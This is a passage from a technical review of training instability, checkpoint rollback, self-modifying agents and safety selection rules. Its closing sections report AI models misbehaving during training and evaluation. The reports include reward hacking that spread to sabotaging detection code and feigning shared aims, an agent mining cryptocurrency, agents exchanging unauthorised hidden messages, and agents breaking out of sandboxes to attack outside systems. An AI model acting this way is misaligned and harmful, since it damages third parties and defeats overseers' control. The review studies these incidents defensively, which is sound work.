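For example, a robot at a junction may have gone straight 70% of the time, left 20% and right 10%. If the data contain hundreds of examples of the first two actions but only four right turns, the new policy still turns right 10% of the time and uses the data to divide the other 90% between going straight and turning left. This prevents the robot from acting on a lucky result from four trials, but if turning right is a bad idea, the robot will keep doing it until the data include enough examples to correct the policy.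 Counting examples works directly only when there are few states, which excludes most robots with cameras or many joints.

Neither method checks whether the accepted policy is itself fragile. Rahn and colleagues add such a check to TD3:

1. The program applies a proposed update to the policy.
2. It makes many trial updates from both the current policy and the proposed one, and runs all the resulting policies.
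3. It compares the average of the worst returns on each side.
4. If the proposed policy's average is too far below the current one's, the program discards the update and restores the previous networks and stored experience.

Within 40 updates, large drops in return were rarer with this method than with ordinary training. But the method needs a simulator, because with 100 trial updates on each side, the program would have to run 200 policies, including some that fall, to decide on one step.

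In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) look for a substitute that needs less computation. Their version of PPO predicts the distribution of possible returns, and reduces an action's advantage when that distribution has heavy tails (extreme outcomes are relatively likely). The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of returns after one further update, averaged over ten training runs.

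| Simulated robot | PPO | PPO with the rejection test | PPO with the penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by about 75% on the last two robots while returns stayed similar, but it made HalfCheetah less stable. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO was already stable on HalfCheetah because its predicted returns tracked the real ones fairly well. Four robots are too few to establish that explanation, so a designer would need to measure the spread on their own robot before relying on the penalty.

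### Loss spikes in large language models

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The text is fixed, so a bad update cannot spoil the data, but it can still spoil the model. A loss spike, for example, is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error during training. The error may fall again by itself, or the developers may have to restart from a checkpoint.

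An unusual batch of text or too high a learning rate can set off a spike. Growing attention scores can cause one more gradually. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, then multiplies the query by each key to get a score. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 100% and determine how much the current token draws on each earlier one. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the largest score can grow steadily during training until attention becomes too concentrated and the gradients spike.

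An attention head gives nearly equal attention to two earlier tokens with scores of 1.00 and 1.02, and raising the first score by 3% hardly changes that. If both scores are 400 times as large, at 400 and 408, the second token gets 99.97% of the attention. A small change in the weights that raises the first score by the same 3%, to 412, then gives the first token 98%.

Gradient clipping is the older protection. If the gradient g is longer than a limit c, the program shrinks it:

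g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖).

Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 scales a gradient of length 50 down to a fiftieth of its size. This reduces the damage from one abnormal batch, but it doesn't prevent attention scores from growing over thousands of steps whose gradients stay below the limit.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with a trillion parameters, introduces a method called QK-Clip that acts on the scores directly. Its developers wanted to use Muon, an optimiser that learns more from each token than the usual ones but had made training unstable. According to Kimi, the program finds the largest score S after each step and calculates

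η = min(t/S, 1),

where t is a threshold. It then shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys so that the scores are multiplied by η. If the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, η is 0.25, and halving both the queries and the keys achieves it.

Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of notes on the Kimi K2 report, adds that attention scores soon exceeded 1,000 in a smaller run that used Muon without clipping. In the full run, 12.7% of attention heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none needed it after that. The developers did not train a second trillion-parameter model without clipping, so the number of spikes that clipping prevented is unknown.

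*Motif 3* (2026) reports using the method but checking only every ten steps. Its threshold was 100 in the main training and 200 in a later stage with texts of 256,000 tokens. Checking is awkward because fast attention software never stores the full table of scores, and recomputing it would be slow for long texts.

A model can have high scores without being in danger. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a finished seven-billion-parameter model whose largest score was already about 4,800, with 26 to 28 heads above 100. The maximum changed by no more than 1% during further training, so no intervention was needed. A threshold of 100 would have cut the largest scores to about a fiftieth and could have damaged a working model. The paper instead set each head's threshold 10% above its largest score in the first ten steps.

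A developer can also change the architecture. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) compares two versions of a model with 6.1 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The standard version had many spikes in the first half of training. The version whose attention heads share information had far fewer, and its loss was 0.015 lower later in training. This comparison is fairer than the one for Kimi K2, but it covers only one pair of runs.

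### When the generating and the training software disagree

After learning from text, many language models go through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and updates make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model is the policy, its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the trust-region bound, with prompts in place of states.

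Developers usually generate the answers with one program, the sampler, and calculate the updates with another, the trainer, because this is faster. Even with the same weights, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. If the trainer's probability for each token is 1% higher than the sampler's, the ratio of their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. An update that weighted answers by this ratio would depend almost entirely on a few of them.

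The figure of 21,000 is for the case where all the errors point the same way. If they were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would mostly cancel, and a typical answer would be off by a factor of about 1.4. Real errors can be closer to the first case. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports a mismatch equivalent to a factor of about 7,000 on long answers, measured with a sampler that used low-precision numbers.

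In their experiments, outdated weights did more harm than rounding differences, which stayed about the same size throughout training. To save time, a sampler often keeps writing answers with old weights while the trainer updates its own. The gap between them grows with every update and also distorts the updates, which can widen it further until the sampler receives the new weights.

Li and colleagues compared two corrections. Importance weighting multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capped at 2. Score centering corrects a bias that appears even when all possible next tokens are equally good and a correct update would change nothing. For example, if the sampler picks a token 51% of the time and the trainer gives it a probability of 50%, the token appears slightly too often in the data, so a positive advantage wrongly makes it more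 likely. Score centering subtracts the average effect of this mismatch from the update.

In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, with three runs for each method. The model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training without a mismatch. The outdated sampler kept its original weights for all 40 steps, which is a severe test.

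| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Outdated sampler | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Importance weighting | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Both corrections | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Without a correction, training on outdated answers made the model worse. PPO did no better and ended at 0%. In these runs, PPO's clipping compared each new policy with the trainer's policy just before the current batch, so it limited how much the policy changed in each batch but not how far it drifted from the sampler's policy over many batches.

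Importance weighting also stops working when the gap gets too wide. If 1% of tokens have a ratio of 11 and the rest have 0.9, the weights are so uneven that 1,000 tokens are worth only about 500 equally weighted ones. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this effective sample size fell below half the actual number of tokens at step 11. By step 30, the difference between this model and one trained without a mismatch was 152 times the difference between two models trained without a mismatch.

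Li and colleagues therefore combine centering for the rounding differences with clipping for the outdated weights, and copy the current weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half. This kept both models within twice the normal difference between runs. In the larger model, copying the weights prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent. With the outdated sampler, the smaller model solved 31.7% of the puzzles using this method, about the same as with the two older corrections together. The method needs one extra calculation with the sampler's weights at every step.

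Other repairs change the software. Li and colleagues list several from 2025, including programs whose rounding does not depend on which requests the computer processes together, and training in the FP16 number format. FP16 keeps three more binary digits than the usual BF16, so its rounding steps are eight times finer, but it covers a much narrower range of numbers. These changes reduce rounding differences but do not address outdated weights.

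*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) makes the cap on importance weights stricter for tokens that the model is confident about. In tests of three models on five sets of mathematics problems, this cap gave every model its highest average score among the methods compared. Raising very small weights reduced accuracy.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) warns that training with importance weighting can still collapse in long runs, because the mismatch grows as training proceeds. It recommends lowering the learning rate on a schedule. In Li and colleagues' runs with an outdated sampler, halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps the policy took to move the same distance, and the mismatch depended on that distance. This suggests that a lower learning rate delays the problem but slows learning by about as much, unless the developer uses the extra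 time to update the sampler.

Li and colleagues found that comparing the two policies only on text written by the sampler missed some collapses. Once in use, the trained model writes its own text, and a mistake in its first sentence can lead it to write passages that the sampler would never have produced.

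## Checkpoints, rollback and the choice of which version runs

A developer who has stored earlier versions of an agent can return to one when an update goes wrong. This works only if the damage shows up in time, the stored version is sound, and the software chooses the right version to run.

### Restarting a training run

A training checkpoint usually holds the network's weights and the optimiser's record of earlier gradients. Developers can use checkpoints to recover from loss spikes, and the best-known case is PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), its developers saw roughly 20 spikes. When the loss spiked, they returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had caused the spike. The developers of another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

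Skipping the data works only if the data caused the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested an automatic version of the method, which skipped a batch and restored an earlier optimiser state whenever the batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations from recent values. More spikes followed. The paper's explanation is that the weights and optimiser state were already unstable, so another batch could set off the next spike. If so, a checkpoint from just before the spike contains the same instability, and the developer has to go back further or change a setting.

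Many loss spikes need no rollback. In a two-parameter model described in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the jump carries the weights to a flatter region where training is stable. *BioMatrix* (2026), on a language model trained further on biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found almost the same error on held-out data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to chance. Its software skips the affected update, mixes the data back into later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists, so no training has to be repeated.

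The most detailed recent record is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six language models (unrelated to Kimi K2). The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Every half hour, a monitor checked for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. The table counts every rollback of more than 250 steps, including any that followed a hardware fault.

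| Parameters | Training steps | Rollbacks | Longest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion | 0.45 million | 40 | 4,217 |

The longest rollback of the largest model discarded training on about 140 billion tokens. Size does not explain the differences between models, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed more rollbacks than any other. The data does not explain them either, because the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on the same batches in the same order.

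In the first phase of the largest model's training, 69% of the spikes were in stretches that the developers later discarded. The finished model's training history still contains 154 spikes. The earlier *K2-V2* (2025) also describes rolling back only when a spike crossed a set threshold.

A fixed loss threshold can become outdated during training. The largest model's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase. The developers then changed the data mix. After 50,000 steps of the second phase the loss was 1.01, so a normal step was now above the monitor's lower threshold. According to the report, the thresholds must be retuned when the range of the loss shifts.

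### How often to save

Saving takes time, and so does repeating work after a failure. If a save takes δ hours, the developer saves every T hours, and failures are M hours apart on average, the share of time lost is about

δ/T + T/(2M).

The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2δM).

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours of training on 504 processors, so the mean time between them (M) was about 56 hours. If a save takes 17 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 44 minutes, which loses 1.3% of training time, while an interval of 2.2 hours loses 2.2%. In two training phases, the developers' actual interval was about three times the calculated optimum.

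The formula assumes that someone notices the failure at once and that the latest checkpoint is sound. Shravan had to resume from step 2,909 because the checkpoint from step 3,009 was corrupted. If a fault stays hidden for two days, recovering from it requires a checkpoint more than two days old, so developers need to keep some old ones. The K2 Team usually kept one from every 5,000 steps.

### Agents that change their own memory, tools or code

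Monitoring training loss doesn't help when an agent changes itself while it works. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four ways such an agent can become less safe: by training its own model, accumulating memories, making or adopting tools, or reorganising its workflow.

For the memory route, an agent solved real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for malicious code while it could see those strategies. For the workflow route, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the steps an agent used to solve coding tasks. The repairs were two short instructions, one to treat memories as references rather than rules and the other to consider safety when combining several answers.

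| Response to requests for malicious code | Before | After the agent changed | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and tended to select the most detailed one. For a malicious request, that could be the most dangerous answer, even though the workflow itself looked harmless.

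Models that trained on tasks they had made up also became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, avoided phishing sites at first but later stopped doing so.

When eight language models made a tool for one task and were then given a second task where using it might be unsafe, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another test, six models were asked to adopt software projects with hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of the projects, and an instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. The agents handled tools badly, but there was no earlier version to compare them with, so these results don't show that self-modification made them worse.

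How fast safety declines matters for rollback. During self-training, safety eroded gradually. In a simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory, safety stayed steady and then collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and so learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A developer could restore the memory from round 50 and lose little.

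A gradual decline leaves no obvious checkpoint to return to. Suppose a rule rejects any update that lowers the rate of safe responses by more than one percentage point. Forty updates that each lower the rate by half a point would all pass, and together they would lower it by 20 points. To catch this, the developer has to compare each version with the original as well as with the one before it.

### When every candidate fails

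Testing every version does not settle what should run when none passes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that must have permission before they act. (This group is different from the one that developed the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The tasks covered access to user sessions, writing files inside a permitted folder, approval for tools, and the consent of a simulated user.

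Each history begins with a correct program, called the founder. In every generation, a language model edits a program to make it clearer or reduce the resources it uses, with instructions to preserve all the permission rules. Checking permission uses a lot of resources, so reusing an old answer is an obvious shortcut. The simulated environment records every action separately from the program's own output. A program counts as fully correct only if it follows the permission rules and completes all the permitted work.

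Let w be the program in use before the current generation, and let A be the set of programs that pass the tests, out of w and two new candidates. A common way to choose the next program, the keep rule, is

next program = the best-ranked program in A, if A is not empty; otherwise w.

The second half of the rule is the dangerous part, because w may itself have just failed.

One recorded test contains four requests to publish something, and the user withdraws consent after the second. A program in the study asked for consent once and then published all four times. Asking uses 12 units and publishing uses 1, so the program used 16 units in total. Suppose this is the current program and the editor proposes two hypothetical candidates.

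| Program | Permitted requests completed | Published without consent | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current: asks once | 2 of 2 | 2 | 16 | Fails |
| Candidate A: asks at the first and fourth requests | 2 of 2 | 1 | 27 | Fails |
| Candidate B: never publishes | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 | Fails |

No program passes, so the keep rule leaves the current one running, and it goes on publishing against the user's wishes even though the tests worked perfectly. If the founder asks before every request, it uses 50 units and gets all four right. A system with founder fallback would switch to the founder at once. A system with validated rollback would search all the earlier programs for one that passes the present tests, and pause if it found none. In both cases the editor can keep working on a program that uses fewer units in the meantime.

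Zhang and colleagues gave 42 failed programs to each of two editors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current program and both candidates all failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left an unsafe program running and founder fallback restored a safe one. Those outcomes follow from the rules, so the informative result is that all three programs failed in one case out of six, even with strong editors.

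An unsafe program can also keep running for many generations. In one history edited by the model Devstral 2, one appeared in generation 3 and was still running in generation 12. From generation 4 onwards, it and every proposed replacement failed the full tests. The unsafe program had cut the cost of routine work from 1,584 units to 396, and it took 15 unauthorised actions in the hidden tests.

In a set of 66 histories edited by Sonnet, all ended with a correct program, but 39 ran an unsafe program at some stage. The 66 histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol had a correct program in every generation.

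### Old scores under new rules

A program that passes every test can become unsafe later if the rules change. Suppose an agent holds a permission token with a version number. To save money, the agent stores the result of its permission check and repeats the check only when the version number changes. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which depends on a grant held by someone else. If that person loses the grant, the agent loses its permission, but the version number stays the same, so the agent keeps relying on the stored result. The founder still behaves correctly because it checks every time.

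Zhang and colleagues introduced changes like this into 48 histories that used archives and selection methods from two existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of the 48, selection by stored scores kept choosing an unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing, although each of those archives held a correct program.

In one of these archives, the program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108, though it would have scored zero under the new rules. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were available, but the system kept returning to the round 3 program because nobody had updated the scores. When the researchers retested the whole archive, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the editor wrote any more code.

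After 60 rounds, the programs in all 48 histories with updated scores passed the tests used in selection. On separate tests with new combinations of events, three were unsafe and 43 were fully correct. Under the old scores, 25 were unsafe and six were fully correct. Retesting therefore removed most of the failures, but it could not detect failures that the tests didn't cover.

All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the editor that made no mistakes in the histories where the rules did not change. Perhaps it was better at finding savings that were valid only under the old rules. But on a task with Casbin, a real permission library, Sonnet's programs stayed unsafe instead.

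A self-modifying system chooses which program to run and which to edit, and can retest either one. A separate experiment with 72 histories compared these options. The number of unsafe programs was again 22, by coincidence.

| Programs retested under the new rules | Unsafe programs running at the end | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the one to be edited | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
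| Only the one to be run | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Both | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Retesting only the program to be edited always gave the editor a safe starting point but did not help the users. In 123 of the 132 generations in which an unsafe program ran under the old scores, the editor had just produced a candidate that would have passed. Retesting the program to be run increased the number of tests by 23%.

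A version chosen for rollback has to pass the current tests as well as the old ones. Many engineers would go back to the last version known to work, here the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Of the 72 programs chosen this way, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 more made other mistakes.

Sometimes there is no valid version to roll back to. In 24 further histories, a new requirement invalidated every stored program, including the founder. The editor repaired 23 of them within one generation and the last within two. During that extra generation, the keep rule ran an unsafe program, whereas the alternative paused and did no work.

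### Editing the failed program or the original

An editor can try to repair the failed program or start again from the founder. Zhang and colleagues tested both choices on 42 failed programs from three editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder). Both used the keep rule, the same tests and the same information about the failures. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editor started from the failed version, compared with one when it started from the founder.

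One likely reason is that the founder still contains the missing check, so the editor only has to keep it. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the 42 programs from either version, so the choice of starting point seems to matter most for weaker editors.

An incorrect program can still run during a repair, even when the editor works on the founder. Across 42 histories with a total of 252 generations, a correct program ran in 140 generations when the editor worked on the failed version, in 212 when it worked on the founder, and in all 252 when the system ran the founder until a repair passed.

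### What the checks cost

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 matched sets of histories, each beginning with a correct program and running for 12 generations. Savings are measured relative to the resources the founder uses to do the same work.

| Method | Fully correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, with the keep rule | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
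| Edit the founder, with the keep rule | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the first generation | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |

The two methods with perfect records saved about 17 percentage points less than the first row, but some of the savings in the first row came from skipping checks that the rules required. Blocking, which works like a shield, prevented every unauthorised action but could not repair programs that had stopped doing permitted work, and 35 such programs remained.

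A designer should probably expect savings of less than 43% elsewhere, because half of the founders contained deliberately redundant checks that an editor could safely remove. In the archive experiments, the median saving was 47.9% relative to a redundant founder and only 16.6% relative to a program that checked once per request. The figures in the table also exclude the resources used for testing. If each new version handles only one batch of work before the next revision, the tests use more resources than they save. With 100 batches per version, total resource use including tests was about 65% of the founder's for validated rollback and 63% for full testing.

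The study assumes a correct founder, correct tests and an editor that does not change, and most of its tasks were small and built for it. When language models revised the workflow of simulated airline and shop assistants over six generations, the researchers found no clear increase in unauthorised actions. The results therefore show how a selection rule can preserve a failure, but give little evidence of how often real agents develop one.

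Tests are less reliable and have greater drawbacks when nobody can specify the correct answer in advance. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote themselves instructions for simulated trading. At each update, the agent proposed new instructions, and an acceptance rule either saved them or kept the old ones. The researchers compared an open rule with one whose safeguards required an improvement and no losses elsewhere. An update was harmful if it lowered results on unseen trading tasks.

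| Measure | Open rule | Rule with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that really helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the internal test and unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The last row shows that the safeguards did not make the agent better at predicting which updates would help. They reduced harm mainly by accepting far fewer updates. This was still worthwhile in this experiment, because average results on unseen tasks improved. Offering four candidates instead of one produced better candidates, but it also widened the gap between the best candidate and the one the rule chose, and results on unfamiliar tasks got worse.

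### Steering the process or choosing afterwards

Correcting an agent as it changes, to avoid bad versions, can backfire. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from CLAI, a clinical AI group at Harvard, describes a system of language models that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for detecting symptoms in patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, swung between 100% and zero from one round to the next.

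The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, brain fog after Covid, which 3% of the patients had. At one point the system was 95% accurate but found no cases. Among 1,000 patients, it would miss all 30 who had the symptom and raise 20 false alarms. An acceptance rule based on accuracy would have approved this version.

The group added a guiding agent that watched for such failures and redirected the system. When the system found too few cases, the guide pushed it to find more, but it overshot, and the swings grew. A second approach let the process finish and then picked the best of all the versions. This prevented the collapse. On brain fog, the chosen version scored 331% higher than a word list written by experts.

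CLAI concludes that it is best to let a chaotic process run and then choose the best result. One guiding agent in one system is weak evidence against active correction in general, since a guide that made smaller corrections might have done better. Choosing the best version also requires a reliable score. With only three positive cases in a test set, sensitivity can take only four values, so a version may score best by luck. Most importantly, waiting until the end is safe only if the bad versions have no effect in the meantime. This is true of a system that reads old medical records, but not of one that is already advising doctors.

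### What a rollback leaves in the world

Rollback cannot repair a crashed helicopter or recover refunds that the customer-service agent has already paid. It also cannot unsend messages, restore files deleted without a backup or make leaked passwords secret again.

The amount of such damage depends on how long the bad version runs. Suppose an agent grants 200 refunds an hour and 5% of them are unjustified. A test every half hour limits the damage to about five bad refunds, while a daily test allows up to 240. More frequent tests don't help if the first bad action deletes the only copy of a database, so actions like that have to be checked before the agent takes them.

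Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm. If an agent pays a bill at ten o'clock and someone restores its memory from nine, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. A similar problem can arise when a task restarts. In the training system described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the software saves a checkpoint every two steps, so a failure of the training program loses at most two steps of training. But an interrupted attempt at a task starts again from the original prompt. This wastes only computing time in a sandbox, but an agent with access to a real bank account could repeat transfers it had already made.

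The record of an agent's past actions must be stored outside the part that a rollback replaces, and the agent must check it before acting. A designer can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. If a company holds each refund for a day before paying it, a rollback within that day can cancel the bad ones, but customers with justified claims also have to wait.

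## Large AI models that cause harm while still in training

While still in training, a language model can do damage that restoring an earlier version of the model would not undo. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model attempts a task by running commands on a computer, and a grading program scores the result. The commands have real effects even when the task is only an exercise, so the model can reach other people's systems if the computer has internet access.

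Checks before release come too late to prevent harm during training. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needed safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needed them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, covers its released models but covers internal models only in some cases.

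Such checks also examine a different version of the model from the one that did the damage. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in development may not have finished its safety training and lacks many of the instructions, filters and other controls around a released product. In a test of computer-security skills described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

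The risk during training also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 leads to an unauthorised action, a training run of five million attempts would produce about 50 such actions on average. A test of 1,000 attempts before release would have only a 1% chance of revealing one, even if the finished model took such actions at the same rate.

### How cheating in training can spread

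Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a test program report success when the code is wrong. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a model that had only learned to predict text about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through specially written documents or through its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where cheating was possible.

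The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores on every test of broader misbehaviour rose sharply, although no task had rewarded that behaviour. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, in about half its answers its reasoning involved pretending to share the developers' aims.

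Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversations would have approved the model.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable there. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being malicious. The developer still has to fix the tasks to stop the cheating itself.

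In the experiment, a harmful version of the model emerged just as the training score improved. The researchers had planted the knowledge of how to cheat and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this result.

OpenAI found a related pattern, without planting anything, when it investigated a serious incident in July 2026. It reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. As the run went on, agents more often tried to find hidden files, probed the limits of their tools, and sent each other unauthorised messages when they were supposed to work alone. Training had reinforced some of the cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to do similar things later.

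### Incidents in training and in evaluation

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by Alibaba researchers, describes an early case involving an agent called ROME. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where ROME was training. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using its tools. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do either, and neither helped with its tasks. The first warning came from ordinary network security, which many research groups would not consider a safety test for a model.

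At OpenAI, agents in training runs that began in May and June 2026 found ways to exchange messages through a shared software service and to reach the internet, although the developers had enabled neither. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know what the messages meant, and they rebuilt the service and allowed security evaluations to resume.

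The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, happened during those evaluations. OpenAI was testing several models with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. When agents could not solve them, they looked for answers elsewhere and broke into systems at both companies. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they carried on because they believed the grader would require more. Some agents refused to take part.

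In the next event, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. It reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the event to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September.

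| Event at OpenAI | Stage | Time before a response began |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet on 26 May | Training | 40 days, though one team noticed within days |
| Agents regained access on 8 July and later attacked Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11 days |
| A model reached the internet on 20 September | Training | About 18 minutes |

An evaluation does not change the model's weights, so an agent that breaks out of one test is no more likely to break out of the next, unless it has left messages for other agents. In training, a break-out that earns reward makes later break-outs more likely. A break-out can do just as much damage to outsiders in either case.

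Outside testers had incidents too, with models that were not learning at the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access for a security evaluation, and some acted against real people and systems. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest evaluations until it had tighter internet controls and live monitoring. OpenAI also describes an incident at the testing company Irregular, where a configuration error let models onto the public internet.

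### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller models. According to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

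After the break-out of 20 September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days, which fits the restart on 1 October. Since then, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without live internet access.

The August work did not prevent the September break-out, but the response was far faster. The first pause followed an attack that had already harmed another company, while the second followed a small breach that the monitors had caught.

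### Isolating the training environment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around a model in training:

1. A sandbox, or restricted software environment, limits what the model's programs may do.
2. A virtual machine separates those programs from the computer underneath.
3. A network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

A model still has to learn how to search and use websites, so OpenAI built what it calls an offline world from stored web pages. It then had teams of its strongest models attack the barriers, a form of testing called red-teaming. The models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without the monitors noticing. They did find ways out of virtual machines and a hidden way for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI had kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging and authentication,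 and Business Standard reports that the models found weaknesses in almost every one.

These tests were good at finding faults, but they are weaker evidence that no serious fault remains, because the next model may be a better attacker than the models that tested its environment. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend repeating the attacks with checkpoints from the training run itself, after a safety analysis. If a checkpoint can escape from a closely supervised copy of the environment, the developer finds out before a later version tries to escape unsupervised.

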